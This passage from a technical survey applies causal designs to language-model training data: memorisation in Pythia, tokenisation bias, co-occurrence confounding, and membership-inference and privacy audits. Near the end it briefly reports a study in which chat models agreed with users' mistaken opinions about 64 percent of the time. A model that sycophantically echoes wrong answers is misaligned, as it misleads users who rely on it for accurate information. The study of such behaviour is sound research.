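The second variance is smaller than the first whenever ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.95, the variance is a tenth as large and the standard error is about a third as large. The reduction has the same source as in paired training runs, except that here each text is paired with itself.

### Memorisation in the Pythia models

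Lesci and colleagues applied the method to six models from the original Pythia family, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The developers trained all six on the same text in the same order, and published that text along with regular checkpoints. Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded data order.

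The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treat every 1,000 consecutive batches as one group that the model trained on at the same time. They drew 100 sequences from each group, 14,300 in all, and 2,000 from a held-out set. They scored the sequences at 96 checkpoints, from the start of training to the end of the first pass through the data at step 95,000. This required about 1.6 million scores per model, but they could calculate them on a server with a single graphics processor, without training anything.

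Lesci and colleagues call the estimates for every group at every checkpoint a memorisation profile. With 95 groups in the first pass, a profile has 4,560 estimates for groups the model has already trained on. At the usual 5 percent level, more than 200 of these could appear significant by chance, so they used confidence intervals that account for the number of estimates.

Immediately after training on a group, the models showed stronger memorisation of it if it came early in the run rather than late. This initial effect broadly followed the learning rate, which fell along a smooth curve for most of training. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing detectable by the next checkpoints. On average, the effect faded and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. At the end of the first pass, many groups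 no longer showed a significant effect, and the groups from the last part of the run showed the strongest effects.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this recency effect. When the rate is high, each update changes the weights a lot, so the model learns new text strongly but also overwrites more of what it learned before. Later updates are smaller, so they have a weaker immediate effect and erase less. This is plausible and fits the finding by Jagielski and colleagues that models forget text they saw early on. But all six models followed the same schedule, so the learning rate, the model's ability and the amount of training left changed together during each run. The difference-in-differences estimates the effect for each group of text, but it cannot show which of these three factors makes the effect differ between groups. Separating them would require runs with other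 schedules.

The lack of a significant effect for some groups also doesn't show that the models had forgotten them. Each group has only 100 sequences, and averaging over many groups revealed effects that were too small to detect in a single group. Placing sensitive text early in training, as Lesci and colleagues advise, would probably reduce how much of it the model retains, but the model might still retain some of it.

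The developers of Pythia had previously found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the difference between that finding and theirs to the choice of measure and statistical method. Their own results support the idea that the measure matters, because most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when they counted how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct. Training on a text can make the right token more probable without making it the most probable. The accuracy of the top guess may still be the relevant measure for a company worried about verbatim copying.

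Profiles were similar enough across model sizes that the 12-billion-parameter model's pattern could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model, though less well from the two smallest models. Lesci and colleagues measured similarity by correlation, which compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their overall levels. Larger models memorise more, so a small model can be used to predict which parts of the data a large model will retain best, but not how well it will retain them.

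### Subwords on either side of a cutoff

Trained and held-out documents usually come from the same source. In other cases, developers select the treated items because they are different, so trends as well as levels are likely to differ. One example is the vocabulary of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into subwords (words or pieces of words that a language model processes as single tokens). The tokeniser keeps "hello" as one token if it is in the vocabulary, but otherwise might split it into "he" and "llo". This affects the probability the model assigns to the word, although ideally it would not.

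*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this effect. The unit is a subword v, the treatment is including v in the vocabulary, and the outcome is the average log-probability that the model gives to v's characters in the contexts where they appear. Y₁(v) is the outcome with v in the vocabulary, and Y₀(v) is the outcome without it. Comparing all included subwords with all excluded ones would give a badly biased estimate, because tokenisers mainly include common strings, which are easier to predict however they are split.

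The usual algorithms for building a tokenizer's vocabulary add subwords one at a time and stop at a size the developer chose in advance. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in the text into a new subword. WordPiece instead joins the pair that occurs together most often relative to how often its parts occur. Both algorithms produce a ranked list. If the developer stops at 32,000, the vocabulary includes the subword ranked 32,000 but not the one ranked 32,001, although the two are almost equally common.

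This is a regression discontinuity design. Education researchers use the same reasoning to study scholarships, by comparing pupils who scored just above the pass mark with pupils who scored just below it. Let k be a subword's rank and K the cutoff. The continuity assumption is that the averages E[Y₁(v) | k] and E[Y₀(v) | k] both change smoothly with rank at K. If nothing else changes abruptly there, a jump in the observed outcome must come from inclusion in the vocabulary. The effect at the cutoff is

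ψ = lim E[Y(v) | k] as k approaches K from below − lim E[Y(v) | k] as k approaches K from above.

The observed outcome is always Y₁(v) below the cutoff and Y₀(v) above it. By continuity, the two limits are the averages of Y₁ and Y₀ at the cutoff, so their difference is the average effect there.

Very few subwords lie right at the cutoff, so Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 around it and fitted the regression

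Y(v) = α + β(k/1000) + ψW(v) + error,

where W(v) is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The β term allows for the fact that lower-ranked subwords may be harder to predict. Suppose the window has 2,500 subwords on each side, and log-probability falls by 0.1 for every 1,000 ranks. The average ranks of the two groups are 2,500 apart, so simply comparing the groups would exaggerate the effect by 0.25. The regression removes this, provided a straight line describes the trend well.

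Lesci and colleagues checked how much their estimates depended on these choices. The estimates were unstable with windows below 500 subwords but settled once there were at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting flexible curves instead of a straight line gave similar estimates. They also excluded any subword contained in a longer one in the vocabulary to avoid a form of interference, since the model sees "he" as a separate token less often when "hello" joins the vocabulary.

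### How much the vocabulary matters

The method needs the ranking of subwords beyond the cutoff, which developers rarely publish even for open models. Lesci and colleagues therefore built their own list of 320,000 subwords, cut it at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained new models. With this design, they still did not have to train a second model without each subword.

In a model with 57 million parameters and a BPE vocabulary of 32,000, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for included subwords and −10.60 for excluded ones. Inclusion therefore raised the log-probability by 2.88 nats (natural-log units), making the same characters nearly 18 times as probable. With WordPiece, the effect was 2.51 nats. In models with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. It was weaker with the 8,000-subword vocabulary than with the two larger ones, possibly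 because even the excluded strings near that cutoff are common enough for the model to learn well.

A perfect model would give a string its true probability regardless of how the tokeniser split it, so the effect would be zero. A completely untrained model gives each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, so a word split into two tokens is 32,000 times less probable than a word kept as one, a difference of about 10.4 nats. One would expect training to reduce the effect steadily from that level towards zero. The effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps, but it then grew slowly for the rest of training in the small models and did not appear to decline in the larger ones.

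Lesci and colleagues conclude that the bias may persist in language models, but that remains uncertain for models of ordinary size. The effects were similar in the 340- and 850-million-parameter models, which suggests that the bias does not simply shrink with scale, though there was only one run at each size. Most of the models also processed about 13 billion tokens from a six-gigabyte corpus, so they must have trained on the same documents several times, unlike most large models.

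The estimate applies to subwords near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues argue that it may hold further away because the fitted trend is almost flat, but a flat trend among included subwords only describes Y₁. For a very common word such as "the", nobody observes Y₀, and the effect of excluding it could be quite different. One reason to expect such variation is that the effect is weaker with the smallest vocabulary, whose cutoff falls among more common strings.

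The same limit applies to Lesci and colleagues' suggestion that tokenisation disadvantages languages with less training data, whose words tokenisers tend to split into more pieces. The mechanism is credible, but they estimated the effect in English text, mainly by comparing one token with two, so the size of the disadvantage in other languages is unknown.

### Adjusting for confounders in the training data

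Many properties of training data, such as how often two names appear together, have neither a random order nor a cutoff. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in", it may have learned his birthplace, or it may produce the place that most often appears near his name. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much models rely on such shortcuts without training new models.

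They started with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The world's facts influence which names occur together, for example, and those facts also influence which sentences people write. Standard rules then identify a set of confounders Z to hold constant. If the graph is right, the probability of an outcome Y after setting the treatment X to x is

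P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z of the confounders, and "do" distinguishes setting X from merely observing it.

An invented example illustrates the formula. When a person and place are a common pair in the training text, a model gives that place as its answer 60 percent of the time if it is the one most often mentioned with the person, and 50 percent of the time if it is not. When the pair is rare, the rates are 20 and 10 percent. If common pairs make up 80 percent of the most-mentioned group but only 20 percent of the other group, the raw rates are 52 and 18 percent, a difference of 34 points. If the two groups are the same size, half of all pairs are common. Giving common and rare pairs equal weight within each group changes the rates to 40 and 30 percent, an effect of 10 points.

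Each unit in the study combines a subject, an object, a relation and a sentence pattern, such as "Paris", "France", "capital of" and "[X] is the capital of [Y]". Elazar and colleagues counted how often these occurred in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the text BERT was trained on. They matched each treated unit with a similar untreated one. The table gives the average effects on the probability that the model answers with the unit's object.

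| Treatment | Matched comparison | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact statement appears in the training text | The same fact in wording that does not appear | 2.95 points | 4.14 points |
| The object is the most common one with that pattern | The next most common object, same subject and pattern | 12.42 points | 9.27 points |
| The object is the most common one with that subject | The next most common object, same subject and pattern | 18.54 points | 19.81 points |

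For the last comparison, the prompts also included 194 patterns with a different relation but the same type of answer, such as "is located next to the border with" in place of "is located in". A model that ignores the relation would give the same answer to both. Elazar and colleagues found effects across 32 models, including the 25 MultiBERTs, and concluded that the models rely on shallow associations.

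They interpret the 18.54 figure as the share of BERT-base's predictions that are based on the most common object. An average effect does not support that interpretation, because decreases on some prompts can offset increases on others.

A more serious concern is that the analysis may leave out confounders. One example from Elazar and colleagues compares Apple and Google as answers to "Safari is a product of". Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. Both counts fall in the 100 to 1,000 range, so the analysis treats the pairs as alike except that Apple is the most common. The model answers "Apple". But presumably many of the sentences with Apple state or imply that Apple makes Safari, while those with Google do not. This difference in meaning could easily matter more than Apple's lead of 13 sentences, and the adjustment controls only for the number of sentences.

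The patterns with altered relations help, since knowing who makes Safari should not determine who bought it. But the factual prompts still have the problem, and they contribute to the same average. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume there were no unobserved confounders, could not test this assumption, and left for later work an analysis of how sensitive the results are to it. Finding the effect in 25 models with different seeds does not solve this problem, because all 25 trained on the same text and share any confounding in it.

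In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) later tested the role of co-occurrence by changing the data. They identified facts that two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, first learned at a particular early checkpoint. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object, and repeated that stretch of training. This meant replacing 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for the relation.

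Replacing every document that mentioned the subject or the object of a fact stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but it meant replacing 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the larger replacement did not simply damage the models. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the object to an earlier point in training, the models learned more of the facts early.

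These experiments provide much stronger evidence than the adjustment does that documents containing both names help a model learn a fact. They cannot show how much of the learning depends on co-occurrence over the whole run, because the models had already seen other such documents before the repeated stretch. They also do not show that the models rely on a shallow association, since replacing the documents that mention Paris and France also removes those that say Paris is the capital of France. Separating the effect of the names appearing together from the effect of the stated fact would require edits that keep both names but change what the documents say about them.

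### Why these designs cannot isolate one item

Each design has to average over items, and the average answers a different question in each case.

| Design | What it averages over | What remains unknown for one item |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Sequences that one model trained on at about the same time | How this sequence's score would have changed without training on it |
| Regression discontinuity | Subwords near the cutoff, and the contexts of each | How probable this subword's characters would be under the other tokenisation |
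| Adjustment for confounders | Combinations of subject, object, relation and pattern | Whether the model would still give this answer if another object were the most common |

In the earlier example, parallel trends implies that trained text would have gained 0.20 on average without its own batch. Any particular sequence might have gained much more or less, depending on what else the model was trained on in the meantime. If these individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.30, the average over 100 sequences has a standard error of only 0.03, because most of the deviations cancel out. A single sequence's deviation has nothing to cancel it, so if its score rises by 0.50, training on it may have contributed all of that rise or very little.

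This matters because people often care about exceptional items. An average effect of 0.30 could mean that the model memorised every sequence slightly, or that the effect was 3.0 for one in ten sequences and zero for the rest. Someone whose private letter was in the data would probably be concerned only in the second case, and the average would not show whether the letter was among the memorised sequences.

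Researchers can estimate the effect of a single text by training many models with it and many without it, but this averages over training runs, so the estimate describes the training procedure rather than one finished model. Influence functions are meant to avoid retraining by calculating how the model's parameters would change if one example counted slightly less. As Lesci and colleagues note, this calculation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is not true of language models.

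Even repeating the run with the same seed and one document removed may not isolate that document's effect. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, and the results still varied, which they attribute to distributing the work across several processors. If removing a document changes the model by less than this variation, a single rerun is not enough to detect the effect.

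## Randomly including examples and testing for membership

If a single rerun cannot separate a document's effect from chance, the natural remedy is to train many models with the document and many without it. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with two that require less training. One uses a single training run, and the other uses a model that somebody else has already trained.

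In all three designs, the unit is an example and the treatment is including it in the training set. The outcome is a score that tends to be higher for examples the model has trained on, such as their log-probability under the model. Privacy researchers call the included examples members and the others non-members. A membership inference attack guesses from the score whether an example is a member, and researchers usually take a high success rate as a sign of memorisation. Even and colleagues instead define memorisation much as Lesci and colleagues do, as the average effect of inclusion on the score, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The attack's success rate can fail to reflect this effect when members and non-members differ in other ways.

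| Design | What decides whether an example is a member | Equivalent in causal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs | A coin flip for one example in each run | Randomised trial |
| One run | A separate coin flip for each of many examples in the same run | Randomised trial with interference |
| No run | The developer's earlier choices | Observational study with interference |

### Many runs

The direct method is to leave out one example and retrain. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used it to define memorisation in image classifiers. For example i, with label yᵢ, it is

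P(model predicts yᵢ | trained on all the data) − P(model predicts yᵢ | trained on all the data except i),

where the probabilities cover the random choices of training, such as initial weights. Estimating this with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for every example. For 50,000 images and a σ of 0.1, that is about five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation this takes by leaving out many examples at once. They trained each model on a random 70 percent of the data, then compared, for each image, the models trained on it with the models that were not. Every model helps estimate the effect of every image, so about 1/σ² runs are enough for the whole dataset. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For any given image, about 1,400 models were trained on it and 600 were not, so the standard error of the difference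 is at most 2.4 percentage points. About 32 percent of the images had a memorisation estimate of 0.3 or more, and many of these were unusual or mislabelled.

Using random subsets to save compute slightly changes what is measured. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a mislabelled photograph, and a model predicts the wrong label only if it trained on at least one of them. Removing one copy from the full dataset has no effect, because the other remains. In a random 70 percent subset, however, the other copy is missing about 30 percent of the time, so the subset method estimates that including a copy raises the probability of the wrong label by about 0.3. Both results are correct, but the second is the copy's effect in a smaller dataset, where it has fewer substitutes.

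Both methods measure an average over the random seeds of a training recipe, and that average doesn't determine what happened in a particular model. Suppose that 90 percent of models label a photograph correctly if they trained on it, and 50 percent do if they didn't, so the average effect is 40 percentage points. Some of the models that trained on the photograph and label it correctly would have done so without it. If training on it never makes a model worse, these are 50 of every 90. If it helps some seeds and harms others, they could be as few as 40 of every 90. The averages don't show whether a particular model would have succeeded anyway.

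*MAGIC* (2025) makes the same point about methods that predict the effect of changing the data. Averaging perfect predictions for individual models would give the effect for the recipe, but a method could predict that average perfectly and still be wrong about a specific model.

Measuring the effect in one model requires removing every other difference between two runs. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) did this by training pairs of models that were bit-for-bit identical until one received an added passage. The passage was 194 tokens long and took up one row of a 256-row batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Training was deterministic afterwards, so every later difference came from the passage. The two models' weights ended up far apart, yet models with weights between theirs performed almost as well. This gives a true counterfactual for a single example, but each one needs a full training run and applies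 to one seed.

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a training example affected a model's loss on a query. They combine the gradients of the loss on the example and on the query with the curvature of the training loss. The calculation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the usual adjustments for networks that violate this assumption change the quantity being estimated. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that influence functions can also miss redundant examples, when only removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. Researchers can check the scores by retraining on random subsets. For instance, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compares them with the losses of 100 GPT-2 models, each trained on half of a dataset. The evidence on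 language models is mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found poor performance in most of its tests. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a grammatical pattern or a fact. The examples with the highest influence were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. They also cite a study of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. A high influence score is therefore a reason to test an example by retraining, but is weak evidence of an effect on its own.

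### One run with many coin flips

A model trained on a random subset of examples provides evidence about many of them at once. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) relied on this to train only one model in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. Their method uses a set of marked examples, called canaries, which can be ordinary data or artificial examples that are easy to recognise. The researcher flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and scores every canary. The difference between the average scores of the included and excluded canaries estimates the average effect of inclusion.

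The coin flips remove confounding, since nothing about a canary influences whether it is in the data. But the canaries share a model, so including one can change another's score. Even and colleagues prove that the estimate is still reliable if training is stable enough that a single example changes the model very little. The estimate applies only to the kind of example inserted, and a strange string of characters may be much easier to memorise than an ordinary email.

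Steinke and colleagues designed the method to check claims of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. In its simplest form, including or excluding that person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers can prove an upper limit on ε for a training procedure, and an audit looks for a lower limit by testing the trained model.

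The argument starts with one canary. Before anyone sees the model, the odds that the canary is in the data are one to one. Seeing the model multiplies those odds by

P(this model | canary included) / P(this model | canary excluded),

and the guarantee says that this ratio is at most e^ε. The odds are therefore at most e^ε to one, and a guess is correct with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

This is 50 percent when ε is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and 98 percent when it is 4.

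Suppose the auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores are members and those with the lowest scores are not, and makes no guess about the ones in between. Let r be the number of guesses and W the number that are correct. Because all the guesses rely on the same model, they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that, even so,

P(W ≥ v) ≤ P(Binomial(r, e^ε / (e^ε + 1)) ≥ v)

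for every v. In other words, the auditor is no more likely to reach any given score than someone making r independent guesses at the maximum success rate. The more general form of differential privacy allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, which adds a small term to the right-hand side.

For example, suppose a developer claims that ε is at most 1 and the auditor gets 85 of 100 guesses right. If the claim were true, the auditor would get at most 73 right on average, and the probability of getting 85 or more would be below 1 percent, so the auditor can reject the claim. Repeating the test with larger values of ε rules out every value below about 1.26 at the 5 percent level, so 1.26 is the audit's lower limit.

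Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained with differential privacy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Their audit, which had access to the weights throughout training, showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the mathematical proof guaranteed that it was at most 4. The gap could exist because the training procedure is more private than the proof guarantees, or because a better attack would have guessed more canaries correctly. An audit that finds little leakage is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds a lot.

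### No run, and a misleading comparison

Outsiders studying a commercial model usually cannot insert anything into its training data. But they can often find some text that was almost certainly in the data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that could not have been, such as pages written after the model's release. Many studies have tested membership attacks on a collection of each.

The collections differ in more than membership. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that cannot leak anything, because its output is always the same whatever its training data. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, anyone can tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary and subjects. An auditor who ignored this difference would wrongly conclude that the model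 had leaked its training data.

Topic can have the same effect. In an invented example, 80 percent of the members are about topic A and 20 percent about topic B, while the non-members have the reverse proportions. Topic A is easier for the model to predict, and the scores are as follows.

| | Members' average score | Non-members' average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
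| Topic B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All examples | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Within each topic, members score only 0.05 higher. The overall difference is 0.23 because most of the members are about the easier topic.

### Weighting the non-members

The comparison would be fair if the non-members had the same mixture of topics as the members. Even and colleagues achieve this by counting some non-members more than others. Let A be 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and let x stand for the features of an example, here its topic. They want the average effect for the members,

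τ = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1].

The first term is the members' observed average score, 0.59. The second, which nobody observed, is the average score the members would have had if the developer had left them out of the data.

Suppose that members and non-members with the same features would have had the same average score without training on them. The missing average is then the non-members' average for each topic, weighted by how common that topic is among the members:

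E[Y(0) | A = 1] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, x] P(x | A = 1).

The propensity score, written π(x), is the probability that an example in the combined collection is a member, given its features. By Bayes' theorem,

P(x | A = 1) = P(x | A = 0) × π(x)/(1 − π(x)) × P(A = 0)/P(A = 1).

Substituting this into the previous line turns the sum into an average over the non-members:

E[Y(0) | A = 1] = P(A = 0)/P(A = 1) × E[w(X)Y | A = 0], where w(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

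In a sample with n₁ members and n₀ non-members, the ratio of probabilities becomes n₀/n₁ and the expectation becomes a sum divided by n₀. The n₀ cancels, which leaves

estimate = (1/n₁) × (sum of Y over members) − (1/n₁) × (sum of w(X)Y over non-members).

This is the inverse-probability-weighted estimator, in the form that gives the effect for the treated group.

With 100 members and 100 non-members in the example, topic A has 80 members and 20 non-members. Its propensity score is 0.8, so each non-member about topic A counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. For topic B the propensity score is 0.2, and each non-member counts a quarter of a time. The weighted average for the non-members is

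(20 × 4 × 0.60 + 80 × 0.25 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.54.

The estimated effect is 0.59 − 0.54 = 0.05, as it should be.

Alternatively, one can fit a model that predicts a non-member's score from its features, then apply it to the members. Here it would predict 0.60 for topic A and 0.30 for topic B, which again averages 0.54 over the members. Even and colleagues also give an estimator that combines the two approaches. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the propensity scores or the predicted scores are correct.

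In real data, the features are more complex than a single topic label, so the researcher has to estimate the propensity scores. Even and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish members from non-members using only the text or image, without using the model under study. They fit the classifier on different examples from those used in the final comparison.

### How well the correction works

Even and colleagues mostly report their results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The correction applies the same weights to the non-members in this calculation.

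All three designs were feasible in a simulation with linear regression. For one training method, many runs and one run both gave an AUC of 0.561. Using non-members from a shifted distribution raised it to 0.669. Weighting by the true propensity scores lowered it to 0.562, but weighting by estimated scores lowered it only to 0.595, leaving nearly a third of the bias. Each example in this simulation had 2,500 features, and a classifier trained on a few thousand examples cannot estimate that many coefficients well. In a second simulation with 400 features, weighting by estimated scores reduced the AUC from 0.616 to 0.512, close to the 0.503 of the one-run design. The correction therefore depends on how accurately the classifier estimates the propensity scores, and real text is more complicated than either simulation.

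The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger and more realistic model. Of the members, 90% were clean images and 10% had added noise, and these proportions were reversed for the non-members. The AUC was about 0.72 without correction and about 0.63 with it. When the non-members were drawn from the same mixture as the members, so that no correction was needed, it was about 0.65. The small difference between 0.63 and 0.65 means little, because the first two figures are listed as 0.75 and 0.66 in an appendix. Weighting removed most of the error with either set of figures.

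In the most informative test on language models, Even and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, on a random half of the titles of White House press statements from Joe Biden's administration. They used the other half as an unbiased reference and titles from Donald Trump's second administration as the shifted non-members. With the Trump titles, the attack appeared almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.95. After weighting, the AUC was about 0.6, close to the result with the unused Biden titles. So most of the apparent memorisation came from the difference between the two administrations' language.

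Even and colleagues also applied the weighting correction to the pretrained Pythia-12B model, using six collections of text with known members and non-members. The two groups were easy to tell apart in the collections of arXiv papers, GitHub code and biomedical articles from PubMed Central. They attribute this to deduplication, the removal of overlapping texts. The uncorrected attack looked successful on these three collections, but weighting removed most of its apparent success. Weighting made less difference in the collections from Hacker News, Wikipedia and the general web, where the groups were more alike.

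Even and colleagues interpret this as evidence of little true memorisation, which agrees with earlier work. But this test has no unbiased reference to check the correction against, and some samples are small. The GitHub collection, for example, has only 268 non-members. Balancing the groups and reserving four-fifths of the examples to train the classifier leaves about 107 examples for each test, and weighting reduces the effective number further.

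The AUC can also be low when training has a real average effect, such as the one the difference-in-differences study found in the same model. Suppose training on a text raises its average log-probability per token by 0.05, and texts differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is only about 0.53. An attack can therefore be almost useless for identifying individual members even when a comparison of many texts would clearly detect the effect.

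### The overlap assumption

Weighting requires every kind of member to also occur among the non-members. This is the positivity condition, which researchers in this setting usually call overlap. If all the members were about topic A and all the non-members about topic B, the propensity score for topic A would be 1, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

Overlap can also be too weak to be useful. In the topic example, the 20 non-members about topic A have 16 times the weight of the others, so the 100 non-members give an average about as precise as 31 unweighted ones would. With the proportions in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 non-members would give an average only about as precise as 12 unweighted ones. Even and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the propensity score to stay below 1 by some fixed margin, and its bound on the error grows as that margin shrinks. In the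 Pythia experiments, they limited the estimated propensity scores to between 0.01 and 0.99. This prevents extreme weights but cannot make up for a lack of comparable non-members.

Publication date is a particularly difficult confounder because it can separate the groups completely. If the classifier uses the whole text, it will often pick up something that reveals the date, such as the name of a new product. Using less of the text increases the overlap between the groups but may miss differences that affect the score. For the Pythia-12B collections, Even and colleagues used counts of common words, which ignore word order. If two texts have the same word counts but one is a widely copied legal notice, the model will predict the notice more easily, and the weights cannot correct for this.

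Researchers can sometimes choose better non-members instead. They can, for example, train a text generator on known members and use its output, which resembles the members more closely than later articles do. Cebere and colleagues used generated text in this way to audit a small GPT-2 model. They still corrected for the remaining differences and accounted for uncertainty in the propensity scores when calculating their limits on privacy leakage.

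### Why membership tests do not prove that a model trained on a text

An average over many texts may be enough to assess a model's privacy, but an author suing a developer wants to know whether the model was trained on one particular book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a membership attack cannot establish this for a commercial model. Convincing evidence would need a low false positive rate, meaning that the test would rarely give a positive result for a text the developer had not used.

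A membership test's false positive rate is the probability that it gives a positive result for a text when the model was trained without that text. In this definition, a hypothetical developer collects the text and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. Measuring the rate directly would mean training models without the text, and an outsider has neither the rest of the data nor the money to do so.

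Testing known non-members on the finished model does not measure the false positive rate for the particular text in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which models trained without a certain text have a loss of 0 on it half of the time and 1 otherwise, while the loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that classifies a text as a member when its loss is below 0.5 makes no mistakes on the other non-members, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but the rate for the text in question is 50 percent. Weighting would not correct this, because it adjusts the average for a group and the problem concerns one text.

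Some researchers avoid differences in date by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. One study of OpenLLaMA, an open model, used arXiv papers from one month on either side. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected the papers much earlier than the rest of the data, in which case none of the supposed members would be in the training data. The method also doesn't test older texts, which are more likely to have been copied around the web and memorised.

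A less obvious flaw in comparing a published text with unpublished drafts is that publishing a text also changes the other texts in the training data. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list, and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the book would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan discussions about him. A fair comparison would need a world in which people had spent years writing about Leo Osborne.

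Membership tests also often classify examples that were not in the training data as members if they closely resemble examples that were, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. A positive result may therefore show that the model memorised a group of similar examples, but not which of them were in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues do think that an author can obtain sound evidence by planning ahead. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, in a part of the page that readers don't see. Later it asks how probable the model finds that number compared with the alternatives. Let N be the number of alternatives, including the true one, and suppose the test accuses the developer if the true number is among the k most probable. If the model did not train on the number and nothing else in its data depends on it, then

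false positive rate ≤ k/N.

The proof needs no assumption about how the model works. The site chose one of N numbers at random, and at most k of them can be among any fixed model's k most probable, so the false positive rate is at most k/N. With a billion numbers and k set at 1,000, that is at most one in a million. The random choice makes retraining unnecessary, as the coin flips do in a one-run audit. A positive result shows that the developer trained on text containing the number, but not that the article changed the model's behaviour in any other way.

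Watermarking is a similar solution, in which the author, or the program that writes the text, uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly and later tests whether the model's output favours them too. The other method that Zhang and colleagues accept is extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage. When a prompt has many plausible continuations, a model is very unlikely to produce the exact passage by chance, so reproducing it is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. The training data may, however, have contained a copy or a long quotation instead of the original.

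Even and colleagues object that canaries and watermarks have to be in place before training, and that extracting a text is much harder than testing for membership. That is a good reason to develop corrections for models that already exist, but it doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' argument, because a corrected average still provides no false positive rate for a particular text. A publisher who planted nothing and cannot extract a passage could use weighting to estimate how much a model memorised from a large archive of texts known to be in its training data, but not to prove that a disputed article was in that data.

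## Comparing matched prompts on a finished model

A researcher who knows nothing about a model's training data can still give the finished model two prompts that differ in one respect and compare the answers. For the sycophantic chat model, the prompts could be a medical question and the same question with "I think the answer is B" added, where B is wrong.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports an experiment with matched prompts. When the prompt included a user's mistaken opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert made little difference, at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

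Experiments like this measure the effect of editing the prompt, not the effect of training. König and colleagues define the treatment effect as a comparison of outcomes under two training recipes, but here both answers come from one recipe. The results would look the same whether the model follows the user's opinion because of preference training or because the people in its pretraining text often agree with each other.

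Comparing a model's responses to two prompts can provide evidence about its training if that training covered only one of the prompts. The comparison can also provide evidence if the researcher gives both prompts to a second model that did not receive the training being studied.

### New problems matched to a public test

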